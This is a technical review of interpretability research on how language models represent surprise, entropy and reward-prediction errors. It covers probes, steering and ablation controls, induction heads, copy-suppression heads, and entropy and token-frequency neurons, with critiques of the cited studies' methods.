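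One way to control for all of these at once is to predict surprise from frequency, position, $H_t$ and $H_{t+1}$ alone, then add the probe's output and measure how much the held-out fit improves. If these four variables explain 45% of the variance and adding the probe raises this to 47%, they account for most of what looked like a surprise signal. A more direct check holds the token fixed, for example by comparing the vectors for "Sydney" in contexts that made the word likely with those in contexts that made it unlikely. This removes the effects of token frequency and identity.

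Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, ran a test of the first kind on a direction that separates good from bad outcomes in a text maze. They tested whether the direction helped predict future reward in a regression that already included surprise, position, turn number and progress. In Qwen3-4B, its share of the held-out fit was 0.033, below the 0.10 threshold they had set for a substantial contribution.

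Searching many features for the best match can also produce a correlation by chance. Over 400 independent observations, the best of 8,192 unrelated features will reach a correlation of about 0.2 with any target. To report a match fairly, researchers need to either correct for this or confirm the selected feature on new data.

Steering needs its own controls, because a large enough push in any direction will change the output. Li and colleagues added their outcome direction to the activations and found that it changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while eight other directions of the same length changed at most 1% each. They then removed the direction in maze runs that included an announcement of the coming outcome. The difference in behaviour between good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. This suggests something steering alone would not have shown, which is that the model hardly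 depended on the direction, at least at the layer they tested.

### Surprise and entropy in Llama-3.1-70B

Few studies have applied this procedure to token surprise. G. and Lindsey did so after finding that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median output entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, against 1.74 on web text. The text's style doesn't fully explain the gap, because when five instruction-tuned models read replies to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. One possible reason is that a model's own tokens rarely surprise it, and that low surprise keeps its next predictions confident.

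They collected activations in three settings: the base model on web text, the instruct model on the same text, and the instruct model on its own replies. In each setting, they binned the activations by each of eight quantities, including the four in the table above, and averaged the activations in each bin. At layer 21 of 80, the averages formed an ordered one-dimensional curve for every quantity in every setting. In the base model, the curves kept much the same shape from about layer 10 to layer 60.

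The directions depended on whether the model had written the text it was reading. On web text, the instruct model's directions were similar to the base model's for most quantities, with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74. The similarity was only 0.07 for $H_t$, the entropy of the distribution that predicted the incoming token. When the instruct model processed its own replies, the directions no longer matched the base model's. G. and Lindsey then kept the model and the chat format fixed and replaced its replies with ones from a small Qwen model. The directions for the two sets of replies were nearly as far apart as before, so chat formatting doesn't seem to be the cause.

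The size of this change is less clear because the paper's main text and appendix report different figures. The main text reports an average cosine similarity near zero between the base model and the instruct model on its own replies, with a modest similarity in the curves' shape (0.2 to 0.5 on a scale that ignores rotation). The appendix reports negative cosines for every quantity, from −0.06 to −0.38, and shape similarities of at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities.

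The comparison may also exaggerate the change, because it matches bins by their value in nats after centring each set of averages. Nearly all entropies are below 1 nat on the model's own replies, while most are above it on web text, so a bin at 0.8 nats is high for the replies and low for web text. If each set is centred on its own mean, the two averages for that bin would point in opposite directions even if the model stored entropy in the same way in both. Fitting a linear probe on one kind of text and testing it on the other would avoid this problem. Even if the change is exaggerated, a probe trained on web text may not work on a model's own replies, so researchers should fit it on the kind of text they want to study.

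G. and Lindsey report no shuffled-label, frequency or position baseline, so their curves are consistent with the model tracking either surprise or something correlated with it. Their stronger evidence comes from changing the input and the activations.

### How surprise changes the next entropy

G. and Lindsey tested how the surprise of a token affects the model's next prediction. They fixed a context, took the model's next-token distribution with entropy $H$, appended one token from it, and recorded the entropy $H'$ of the distribution that followed. They repeated this with tokens at 20 ranks, from the most likely to much less likely ones, to vary surprise while keeping the context the same. They ran the instruct model on 20 chat prompts and 50 web passages, and the base model on the same 50 passages.

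The relative change in entropy was roughly linear in the relative excess surprise:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar in all three conditions. In both models, the intercept $\beta$ was strongly negative for the chat prompts and near zero for web text.

As an invented example, let $a = 0.3$ and take "Melbourne", with $H = 0.80$ nats and a relative excess surprise of 1.9. On web text, where $\beta = 0$, "Melbourne" would raise the entropy by 56% to about 1.25, while a token exactly as surprising as expected would leave it at 0.80. In a chat with $\beta = -0.5$, a token exactly as surprising as expected would halve the entropy to 0.40, and "Melbourne" would raise it only to 0.85. In the chat condition, the model therefore becomes more confident after an ordinary token, and a surprising token mainly prevents this.

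The same relationship should appear when a model writes at low temperature, which makes it favour likely tokens. The tokens' surprise then falls below the entropy on average, so each step should lower the next entropy. In the base model, entropy did decline over the course of low-temperature text, while it stayed about flat at temperature 1. But low-temperature text also tends to repeat itself, and repetition is easy to predict whether or not a model tracks surprise.

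The fit calls for some caution for three reasons. First, both sides of the equation divide by $H$, which can create a correlation when $H$ varies between contexts. A slope fitted within a single context avoids this problem because $H$ is constant there. Second, G. and Lindsey describe the chat measurements as taken at the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. The negative intercept could therefore reflect the opening of a reply, when instruct models have often settled on a topic, rather than chat formatting in general. Third, a rare token changes the content of the text as well as being surprising. There may be more ways to continue after an odd word, and a model could predict this correctly without representing surprise.

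### Steering the two representations

Steering distinguishes these possibilities because it changes the activations but not the text. G. and Lindsey moved the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards each surprise bin by half the bin's distance from the mean. Steering towards high-surprise bins raised output entropy and steering towards low-surprise bins lowered it, in each case by roughly the size of the bin's value in nats.

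They ran a similar test on the entropy of the next prediction, which is just as easy to decode. Steering towards bins from 0 to 0.93 nats changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 on web text. The fitted slopes were 0.011 and 0.035, where a slope of 1 would mean that the output takes on the entropy of the target bin. The model's representation of its output entropy therefore has almost no effect on that entropy.

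The contrast is striking, but the two tests differed in more than the direction steered. For surprise, the researchers steered 40 layers at a strength of 0.5. For entropy, they steered layers 4 to 20 at a strength of 1.5, so they didn't test the entropy representation in layers 21 to 39. A slope of 1 also has no special meaning for surprise, because a nat of surprise need not produce a nat of entropy, and a different strength would give a different slope. I would want to see both directions steered in the same layers at the same strength, and compared with random directions of equal length. G. and Lindsey also don't report removing the surprise directions during ordinary reading, so the model may respond to them without relying on them much, as in the maze study.

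They say they don't know how the surprise representation changes output entropy or what else contributes. The last step may involve neurons that Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found to influence output confidence through the final normalisation. They also don't know how the model distinguishes its own text from other text. It might rely on its style, its default persona or a mismatch with its earlier intentions. The model seems to use a different mechanism when asked outright whether someone prefilled its reply. Some of the experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, all the models were well behind the frontier, and the prompts were simple questions such as "How do vaccines work?". Nobody knows how the signal behaves in an agent, which alternates between reading tool outputs, files and its own writing.

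### Errors about reward

Reinforcement learning has its own kind of prediction error. A program that learns by trial and error keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it compares this estimate with what it has just found out. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

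Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the program estimates that "go left" is worth 5 points. It goes left, receives no reward, and arrives in a state where the best action is worth 9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is $0 + 0.99 \times 9 - 5 = 3.91$. The program then adds a fraction of the error, say a tenth, to its estimate, which rises to 5.39. The error is positive even though the step brought no reward, because the discounted value of the new state is higher than the original estimate.

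Unlike surprise, TD error has a sign that shows whether an event was better or worse than expected, and it is unaffected by improbable events that don't affect reward. If a model solving a maths problem writes "thus" where it would usually write "so", the surprise might be 3 nats with no change in its chance of success. If it writes a wrong product to which it had given a probability of 0.95, the surprise is 0.05 nats, but its chance of a correct answer might drop from 80% to 20%. When the model samples from its own probabilities and $\gamma$ is 1, however, the change in the true chance of success and the excess surprise both average zero.

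### Temporal-difference features in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the text in its prompt. In the main task, it chose left or right twice per episode and received points after the second choice. It played 100 games of 30 episodes and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A Q-learning program described the 70B model's choices better than one that considered only immediate reward (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better).

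They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's residual stream and correlated its features with the Q-learning program's TD errors. The best match, with a correlation of 0.58, was a feature in layer 34 whose activation jumped when the rewards or the connections between states changed without warning. Setting this feature to zero lowered the model's score and made its choices less like Q-learning. Setting the layer's least correlated feature to zero did not make the choices less like Q-learning. This comparison matters because the intervention replaces the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which could do damage by itself.

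In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5-by-5 grid. Four features in layer 40 and above correlated with TD errors at 0.75 or more. Removing them clearly reduced the model's accuracy, while removing unrelated features from the same layers barely reduced it.

The third task had no rewards and bears more directly on token surprise. The model read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a network of 15 nodes in three clusters. In this setting, TD learning can estimate how often each node will come up in the future. Features had a correlation of 0.60 with the TD errors of such a learner, compared with 0.18 for the surprise of a simpler learner that counts how often one word follows another. Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama learns the network through something like TD learning. Removing the best feature cut the accuracy of Llama's next-word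 predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible accuracy was 25%.

The low figure for surprise doesn't rule out that Llama tracks the surprise of incoming tokens, because it refers to the counting program's surprise rather than the model's own. Every node also has four neighbours, so once the network is familiar, each real step has a probability of about 1/4 and a surprise of about 1.39 nats. The surprise of the arriving word then hardly varies, which leaves little for a feature to correlate with. With 401 observations per run and up to 8,192 candidate features, 0.18 is also close to what chance alone could produce, while 0.60 is well above it.

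There is a theoretical reason to think that transformers could compute TD errors. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, describes an earlier theorem, according to which suitable weights make each layer carry out one round of TD learning on the examples in the prompt:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \big(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i\big)\,\phi_i$$

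Here $\phi_i$ describes the $i$-th state, and $w_l^\top \phi_i$ is its estimated value at layer $l$. The bracketed term is the TD error. The rewards are part of the text and the layer below supplies the value estimates, so unlike an exact calculation of token surprise, this computation doesn't need the previous position's final output. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but it doesn't show that Llama has them. Demircan and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately for each task, studied one model in depth, and call for replications in others.

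### The "sparse reward subsystem"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a similar signal in models that solve maths problems. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, not a unit inside an MLP. By analogy with the brain, they call coordinates that predict success "value neurons" and those that predict changes in expected success "dopamine neurons".

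To measure expected success, they cut a solution into paragraphs and let the model finish it several times from each break. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the TD error of that paragraph is about $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. They averaged each coordinate over the paragraph's tokens and trained a small neural network to predict the error from these averages. They then removed more and more coordinates, starting with those the network gave the smallest weights. The correlation between predicted and measured errors stayed fairly stable, so they concluded that a small set of coordinates carries the signal. One coordinate in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

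The rank correlation is modest, averaging 0.28 over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the best layers may do better. That average covers only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3 in either direction. When the researchers also included changes as small as 0.1, the average fell to 0.15. If gains and losses were equally common and the probe captured only the direction of the change, a correlation of 0.28 would mean it got the direction right about 69% of the time.

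Their search experiment, a more practical test, shows that the TD-error probe provides useful information that token probability does not. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidate continuations and the software kept the one with the highest score. Choosing by the probe gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models on MATH500, a set of maths problems. Choosing by average token probability, which favours unsurprising text, gave 64.2%, and choosing at random gave 66.1%. The probe was trained on MATH500, so its result on another problem set, GSM8K, is better evidence that it is useful. There, in one model, it reached 94.4%, against 90.7% for random choice.

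### Interventions on the value neurons

The interventions mainly target the value neurons, which are only indirectly related to an error signal. Setting the top 1% of them to zero in a single layer cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates made almost no difference. Zeroing the top value neurons in layer 2 left factual recall nearly unchanged, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that these neurons are specific to reward.

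I don't find this conclusive. A small disturbance can build up over a long solution, while the answer to a factual question takes only a few words, so general damage would produce the same pattern. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, a 2026 study of "keystone" neurons, found that removing a few neurons can make a model collapse completely, while removing the same number of random or high-norm neurons did not. A collapse therefore shows that the neurons matter, but not what they represent. Xu and colleagues did test several kinds of unusually large weights and activations, and none reproduced the drop, but the paper still lists large activations as a possible confound.

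The choice of neurons is uncertain too. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that L1 regularisation, a common selection method, picks more or less arbitrarily from groups of correlated neurons. Ranking coordinates by the size of a probe's weights may have the same weakness. A sensible check is whether different datasets or models lead to the same neurons. Value neurons do reasonably well on this check. The top 1% in a base model and the top 1% in a version trained with reinforcement learning shared 28% of their combined members, against 0.5% expected by chance.

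The causal evidence for the TD-error signal is weaker. Setting 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers to zero disrupted the layer-5 coordinate. This links the two signals but doesn't show that the model uses the error. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

### Telling a reward error from a record of the outcome

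A direction that separates good from bad outcomes could reflect the outcome itself, the value the model expected, or the difference between them. Li and colleagues' mazes help distinguish these possibilities. In each maze, an unavoidable wind carries the player onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. The text announces this three steps ahead in half of the runs, and states the change in score afterwards in all of them.

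A TD error should be large when the wind comes without warning and close to zero when it was announced, because the announcement has already changed the expected value. But in Qwen3-4B, the outcome was easier to read after an announcement. A direction fitted on announced runs ranked a good outcome above a bad one 83% of the time, compared with 67% for one fitted on unannounced runs (chance is 50%). When the researchers swapped the earlier announcement for its opposite and left the rest of the transcript unchanged, the separation between good and bad outcomes reversed. Swapping the later sentence that reported the landing had little effect. The direction seems to hold a memory of the announcement rather than an error signal.

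After reinforcement learning on the maze, the direction's share in predicting future reward rose from 0.033 to 0.376. Removing the direction at three layers cut the behavioural difference between good and bad announcements by 19%, up from 2% before training. The readout still depended on whether the wind had been announced.

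## Finding the attention heads and neurons that make or correct a prediction

A probe can find a direction that tracks surprise or reward, but it doesn't show which part of the model produces that direction or changes the prediction. To find those parts, researchers look at individual attention heads and neurons. Heads are easier to start with because software can draw a head's attention weights as a grid, with a row for each position and a column for each position it reads from.

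### From an attention pattern to an effect on the output

At position $t$, a head adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O v_s$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$, $v_s$ is the value vector at $s$, and $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the head's values back to the width of the stream. An attention pattern shows only $A_{t,s}$, or where the head reads. It doesn't show the vectors that the head moves or whether anything later in the model depends on them.

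A head can give a token a large attention weight and still copy almost no information from it. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, which seems to serve as a default when a head has nothing to contribute. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of the heads in a GPT-2 model gave the first token at least 30% of their attention.

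Suppose at "is" in "The capital of Australia is", a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and "Australia" a weight of 0.2, and $W_O v_s$ has length 0.1 for the first token and 4 for "Australia". Judged by weight alone, the first token looks four times as important. Multiplying each weight by its length gives 0.08 and 0.8, so "Australia" contributes ten times as much. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared both measures with each input token's influence on the output, which they estimated from the model's derivatives. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.635 for attention weighted by length and 0.534 for raw attention. They combined all heads, so the figures don't show how well either measure works for a single head.

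The next step is direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate how much the head adds to each logit. In the example model, "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by 1.26. If our head adds 1.5 to the "Sydney" logit and 0.3 to the "Canberra" logit, it accounts for 1.2 of that lead.

The calculation treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling, although removing the head would change the scale. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error by comparing the estimates with exact direct effects for every head in GPT-2 Small. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. It was zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

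Direct logit attribution also misses whatever a head does through later components. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for such effects by multiplying heads' outputs by the input weights of neurons that promote a particular token. In GPT-2 Large, one head activated a neuron that promotes "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". GPT-4 wrote descriptions of what these heads respond to, but when it used them to predict a head's activity on new prompts, its average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5.

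Results on newer models also suggest that a few heads rarely account for a whole prediction. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) selected five heads per model and found, using direct logit attribution, that they made up between 14% and 64% of all heads' total contribution towards the correct answer.

To test whether a model's output depends on a head, researchers ablate the head, usually by replacing its output with an average, because setting it to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. As with probes, a fair test measures the effect on new prompts and compares the chosen heads with random ones.

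### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers and question-answering models, mainly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They found that the attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. They also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to claim that the original weights explain the prediction.

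Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them afterwards creates a combination that training would not have produced. Finding other weights that give the same answer also doesn't show that the original weights played no part. When they trained complete models to reproduce the predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a simple diagnostic model than the original ones.

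Both sides debated whether attention shows which words matter. Transformers complicate this question because after the first few layers, the vector at "bed" also contains information from other words. A head that attends to that position may be collecting information that has little to do with beds. Neo and colleagues give a similar reason for not using attention patterns to rank tokens by importance.

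*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tests whether attention heads that seem to track grammar affect GPT-2 Small's predictions. Four heads in the model consistently attend from a verb to its subject. The experiment forced them to attend only to a different noun. For example, in "The flower by the bed is", they had to attend from "is" to "bed". If the model relied on these heads to find the subject, it should then give "made" a higher probability than "blooming" as the next word.

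They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches a sentence with only the true subject ("The flower is") and 0 matches one with only the other noun ("The bed is"). The intervention lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. On this measure, four random heads had a larger effect than the syntax heads in 12.3% of simulations, too often to show that the syntax heads are special. On a second measure, which used the whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.5%, just below their 5% threshold.

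The result fits a modest reading of attention patterns, in which the heads contribute something the model can also get elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still partly applies, since forcing a head to put all its attention on one noun may put it in an unusual state. The experiment also covers only 48 sentences and one small model.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known heads that make a prediction. If a text has mentioned "Port Moresby" and "Port" appears again, an induction head predicts "Moresby". More generally, it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

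Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. If a text contains "Port Moresby" and later repeats "Port", the two heads together make "Moresby" a more likely next token. At the first "Moresby", the head in the earlier layer copies in the identity of the previous token, so that position also records "preceded by Port". At the second "Port", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Moresby". Its value and output matrices then copy the identity of "Moresby" to the current position and raise the logit for "Moresby".

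To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, so that grammar and general knowledge can't help the model predict the copy. They then calculate an induction score, which is the head's average attention from each token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. When the sequence is 65 tokens long, that token is always 64 positions back, so an induction head's attention pattern shows a diagonal line. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) finds 13 to 15 heads that score above 0.3 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, at a sequence length of 128.

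Experiments on normal text show how strong this mechanism is. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023), people and a version of GPT-2 Small predicted words in passages from spoken stories, each repeated without a break. For one passage, the correlation between the model's and people's accuracy across words fell from 0.87 on the first pass to 0.24 on the second, because people improved slowly while the model was already close to perfect. Induction-like attention appeared abruptly at layer 6. When the researchers added a distance penalty to that layer's attention, the model's later predictions became more like people's. This supports a causal role for the layer, though not for any particular head in it.

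Some heads copy meanings rather than exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) ablated both kinds of head on tasks built from vocabulary lists. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads did not affect performance on synonyms. The two roles were less distinct elsewhere, and in OLMo-2-7B, removing the meaning-copying heads also harmed the copying of nonsense tokens. A head with a low induction score may therefore still copy from context.

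### Copy suppression

Copying is often wrong. After "All's fair in love and", components in GPT-2 Small predict "love" again, although the saying ends in "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a head that lowers such predictions. It is called L10H7, which means head 7 in layer 10, with both numbers counted from zero. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers write the prediction "love" into the residual stream at "and". L10H7 computes its query from this stream, so the query contains the predicted token.
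2. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", and the head attends to that position.
3. The head's output points away from the unembedding direction of "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for "war".

The researchers checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For the attention step, they used each token's unembedding vector as the query and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so this could just mean the head matches identical tokens. However, the match was much weaker when they took the query from the token's input representation instead. For the output step, they calculated how attending to a given token changes all the logits. In 84.7% of cases, that token's logit was among the ten that fell most.

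These tests use isolated tokens. To measure how much of the head's behaviour on real text the account explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They kept only the contributions from context tokens that ranked in the top 5% as predictions at the current position, according to the logit lens. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the same token's logit. They then compared the model's output with its normal output, using KL divergence ($\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}$), and did the same after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average ($\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$):

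$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on a large sample of web text. This would be the share if, for example, replacing the whole effect gave a divergence of 0.1000 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.0231. Restricting only the context tokens kept 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only the output kept 81.1%. The copy suppression account is therefore better at predicting which tokens matter than at capturing everything the head writes about them.

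The 76.9% is a share of the head's average direct effect on the output, not of the times it acts. Nor does it let us predict when the head will act or how strongly, which the researchers say they can't explain precisely.

L10H7 corrects predictions without a signal that they are wrong. It responds to a token that the model predicts and that already appears in the context, and it acts before the next token arrives. If the text had continued with "love", the head would have increased the loss on that token. It still reduces the average loss because the model would otherwise copy too confidently.

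In tests where the context contains a false statement, some researchers had described heads such as L10H7 as favouring true answers by suppressing false ones. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) argues that L10H7 may suppress copying in general, in which case it would also suppress true answers copied from the prompt. This suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because removing a copying head leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, which partly offsets the effect of the removal.

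### Suppression in other models

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed copying and suppression through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. Their test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred "Mary" to "John" only 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its average loss on ordinary text, the usual measure of progress, kept falling over the same period and so did not reveal the problem.

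A group of heads was already copying the repeated name. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated, because an output from a single prompt might have introduced another name. This raised the logit of "Mary" by 0.80 relative to "John". In another test, they replaced only the values that the heads read at the first "John" with those for a different name, and the heads then promoted that name.

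At this stage, the head that later did most to lower the repeated name's score gave that name less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin moved that head's fully trained parameters into the early model, they recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement the model made by the end of training, across three model sizes. These models therefore developed the tendency to copy before they developed the correction.

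Evidence from larger and newer models is less detailed. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress an answer when a negation makes it wrong. Restoring these heads' outputs to their values without the negation reversed 21.4% of the negation's effect on the gap between the original and alternative answers, compared with 2.1% for random heads. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%. For one of the heads in the larger model, restoring only what it read from the answer's tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats. This resembles copy suppression, but the experiment doesn't show that the head uses the same query, key and output steps.

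### Entropy neurons

Some neurons change the model's confidence rather than its choice of token. Entropy neurons do this by writing in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in the residual stream barely affect the unembedding's output, and that entropy neurons in the last layer write almost entirely to those directions. These neurons therefore hardly change the logits directly, but they make the residual stream vector longer. The final normalisation divides by the vector's size, so everything else in the vector shrinks.

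Suppose the logits would be (4, 2, 0) without an entropy neuron. The neuron adds a vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, at right angles to the rest of the residual stream and $\sqrt{3}$ times as long. The total length doubles, since $\sqrt{1 + 3} = 2$ by Pythagoras's theorem. Normalisation then halves the part that the unembedding reads, so the logits become (2, 1, 0).

| | Top token | Second | Third | Entropy (nats) |
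|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (4, 2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Logits (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The ranking stays the same, while the entropy nearly doubles. Direct logit attribution would miss this completely, because it holds the normalisation fixed.

Stolfo and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's influence passes through normalisation. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average twice, once normally and once with the normalisation scale held fixed. The effect on the loss was about the same both times for random neurons but much smaller with the scale fixed for entropy neurons, so most of the entropy neurons' influence must pass through normalisation.

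Baroni and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium. Ablating the model's three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. Fine-tuning a control model that kept normalisation weakened these neurons but didn't disable them. The model without normalisation was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86, though disabling these neurons may not be the only reason.

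Entropy neurons seem to reduce overconfidence when a model copies text. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages in GPT-2 Small's input, one neuron became more active during the second copy. Limiting its activation to its average from the first copy reduced output entropy by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads reduced the neuron's activation, so its activity depends partly on them. The neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but reduces it when a confident prediction is wrong. Like copy suppression, it acts before the next token shows whether the prediction was correct.

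### Entropy neurons in later models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons also restrain copying in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a false statement followed by the same statement without its last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", recall "France" or give some other answer.

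Ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 made it switch to copying an answer from the prompt in 2.5% of cases where it had neither copied nor recalled the true answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The corresponding figure for Llama-3-8B was 6.2%. Where Phi-1.5 had recalled the true answer, it switched to copying in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The effect is in the expected direction, but ablating these neurons makes the model switch to copying on very few prompts.

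The study also found that entropy neurons have fairly small output weights in Llama-3-8B but unusually large ones in GPT-2. This affects a result from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which compared entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The paper found that the two sets were nearly the same and concluded that entropy neurons can't explain why the base model and the assistant differ in confidence.

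That would be useful to know, given the very low entropy that G. and Lindsey measured on an instruct model's own replies. But the comparison included only neurons with large output weights, so it could miss other relevant ones. It also compared the neurons' weights, and the same neuron could still fire more or less often after training.

### Token-frequency neurons and the frequency direction

When the context gives few clues, a sensible guess follows the unigram distribution, which is how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia models and GPT-2 Small that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These token-frequency neurons move the output towards the unigram distribution or away from it. One neuron in Pythia 410M moved the output closer to this distribution by suppressing common tokens, which the model otherwise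 predicted more often than their frequency justified.

Later work found the same kind of adjustment in much larger models, but no longer ties it to particular neurons. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for one direction $d$ in the residual stream that the unembedding turns into the unigram distribution. They found it in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with between 0.4 and 405 billion parameters. It was absent in untrained models, so it isn't simply a result of fitting a line in a space with many dimensions. If $\lambda$ measures how far the final vector extends along $d$, the prediction becomes

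$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{unigram}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

where $L_{\text{context}}$ comes from the rest of the vector. Suppose "the" is 400 times as common as "Canberra", but the context part favours "Canberra" by 100 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, "the" wins by 4 to 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, its advantage from frequency shrinks to 20, and "Canberra" wins by 5 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, frequency along this direction no longer matters.

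In ordinary text, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the context became more informative, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens. When they joined two unrelated articles, $\lambda$ jumped at the join and then fell. The jump looks like a response to failed expectations, but it may only mean that the earlier text was no longer useful. The direction also affects behaviour. Reducing $\lambda$ improved the maths performance of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while increasing it or making matched changes in random directions made performance worse.

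Liu and colleagues describe token-frequency neurons as a surface effect of this direction, since any neuron or head can change $\lambda$ by writing along it. This explains how these components affect the output, but not which ones set $\lambda$ in a given context. The value of $\lambda$ also may not capture all of the model's reliance on frequency, because the unembedding can still turn part of the remaining vector into a preference for common tokens, even though that vector is at right angles to $d$.

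### Attention entropy as a sign of conflict

If several items in the context compete for a head's attention, its weights should spread out. Attention entropy measures this spread:

$$H_{\text{attn}}(t) = -\sum_s A_{t,s} \log_2 A_{t,s}$$

A head's attention entropy is 0 bits if it attends to only one position and 1 bit if it divides its attention equally between two. Attention entropy is different from the entropy of the next-token distribution, which can be near 0 even when the model combines information from many positions.

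Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, measured attention entropy on Dutch stories that only seem coherent. In one story, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The models gave this wrong continuation a higher probability when the story had already mentioned an apple than when it hadn't. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the heads whose attention entropy differed most between these two versions were mainly in the upper half of the layers.

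The researchers then removed the contributions of the 25 heads with the largest differences. Surprise at the critical word changed in the versions that mentioned an apple, but not in the version that never did. The same heads also affected results in two further experiments, so selecting heads by attention entropy found ones that matter for this kind of text. A comparison with 25 random heads, like the one Timkey and Linzen made, would show how much these effects depend on the selection method.

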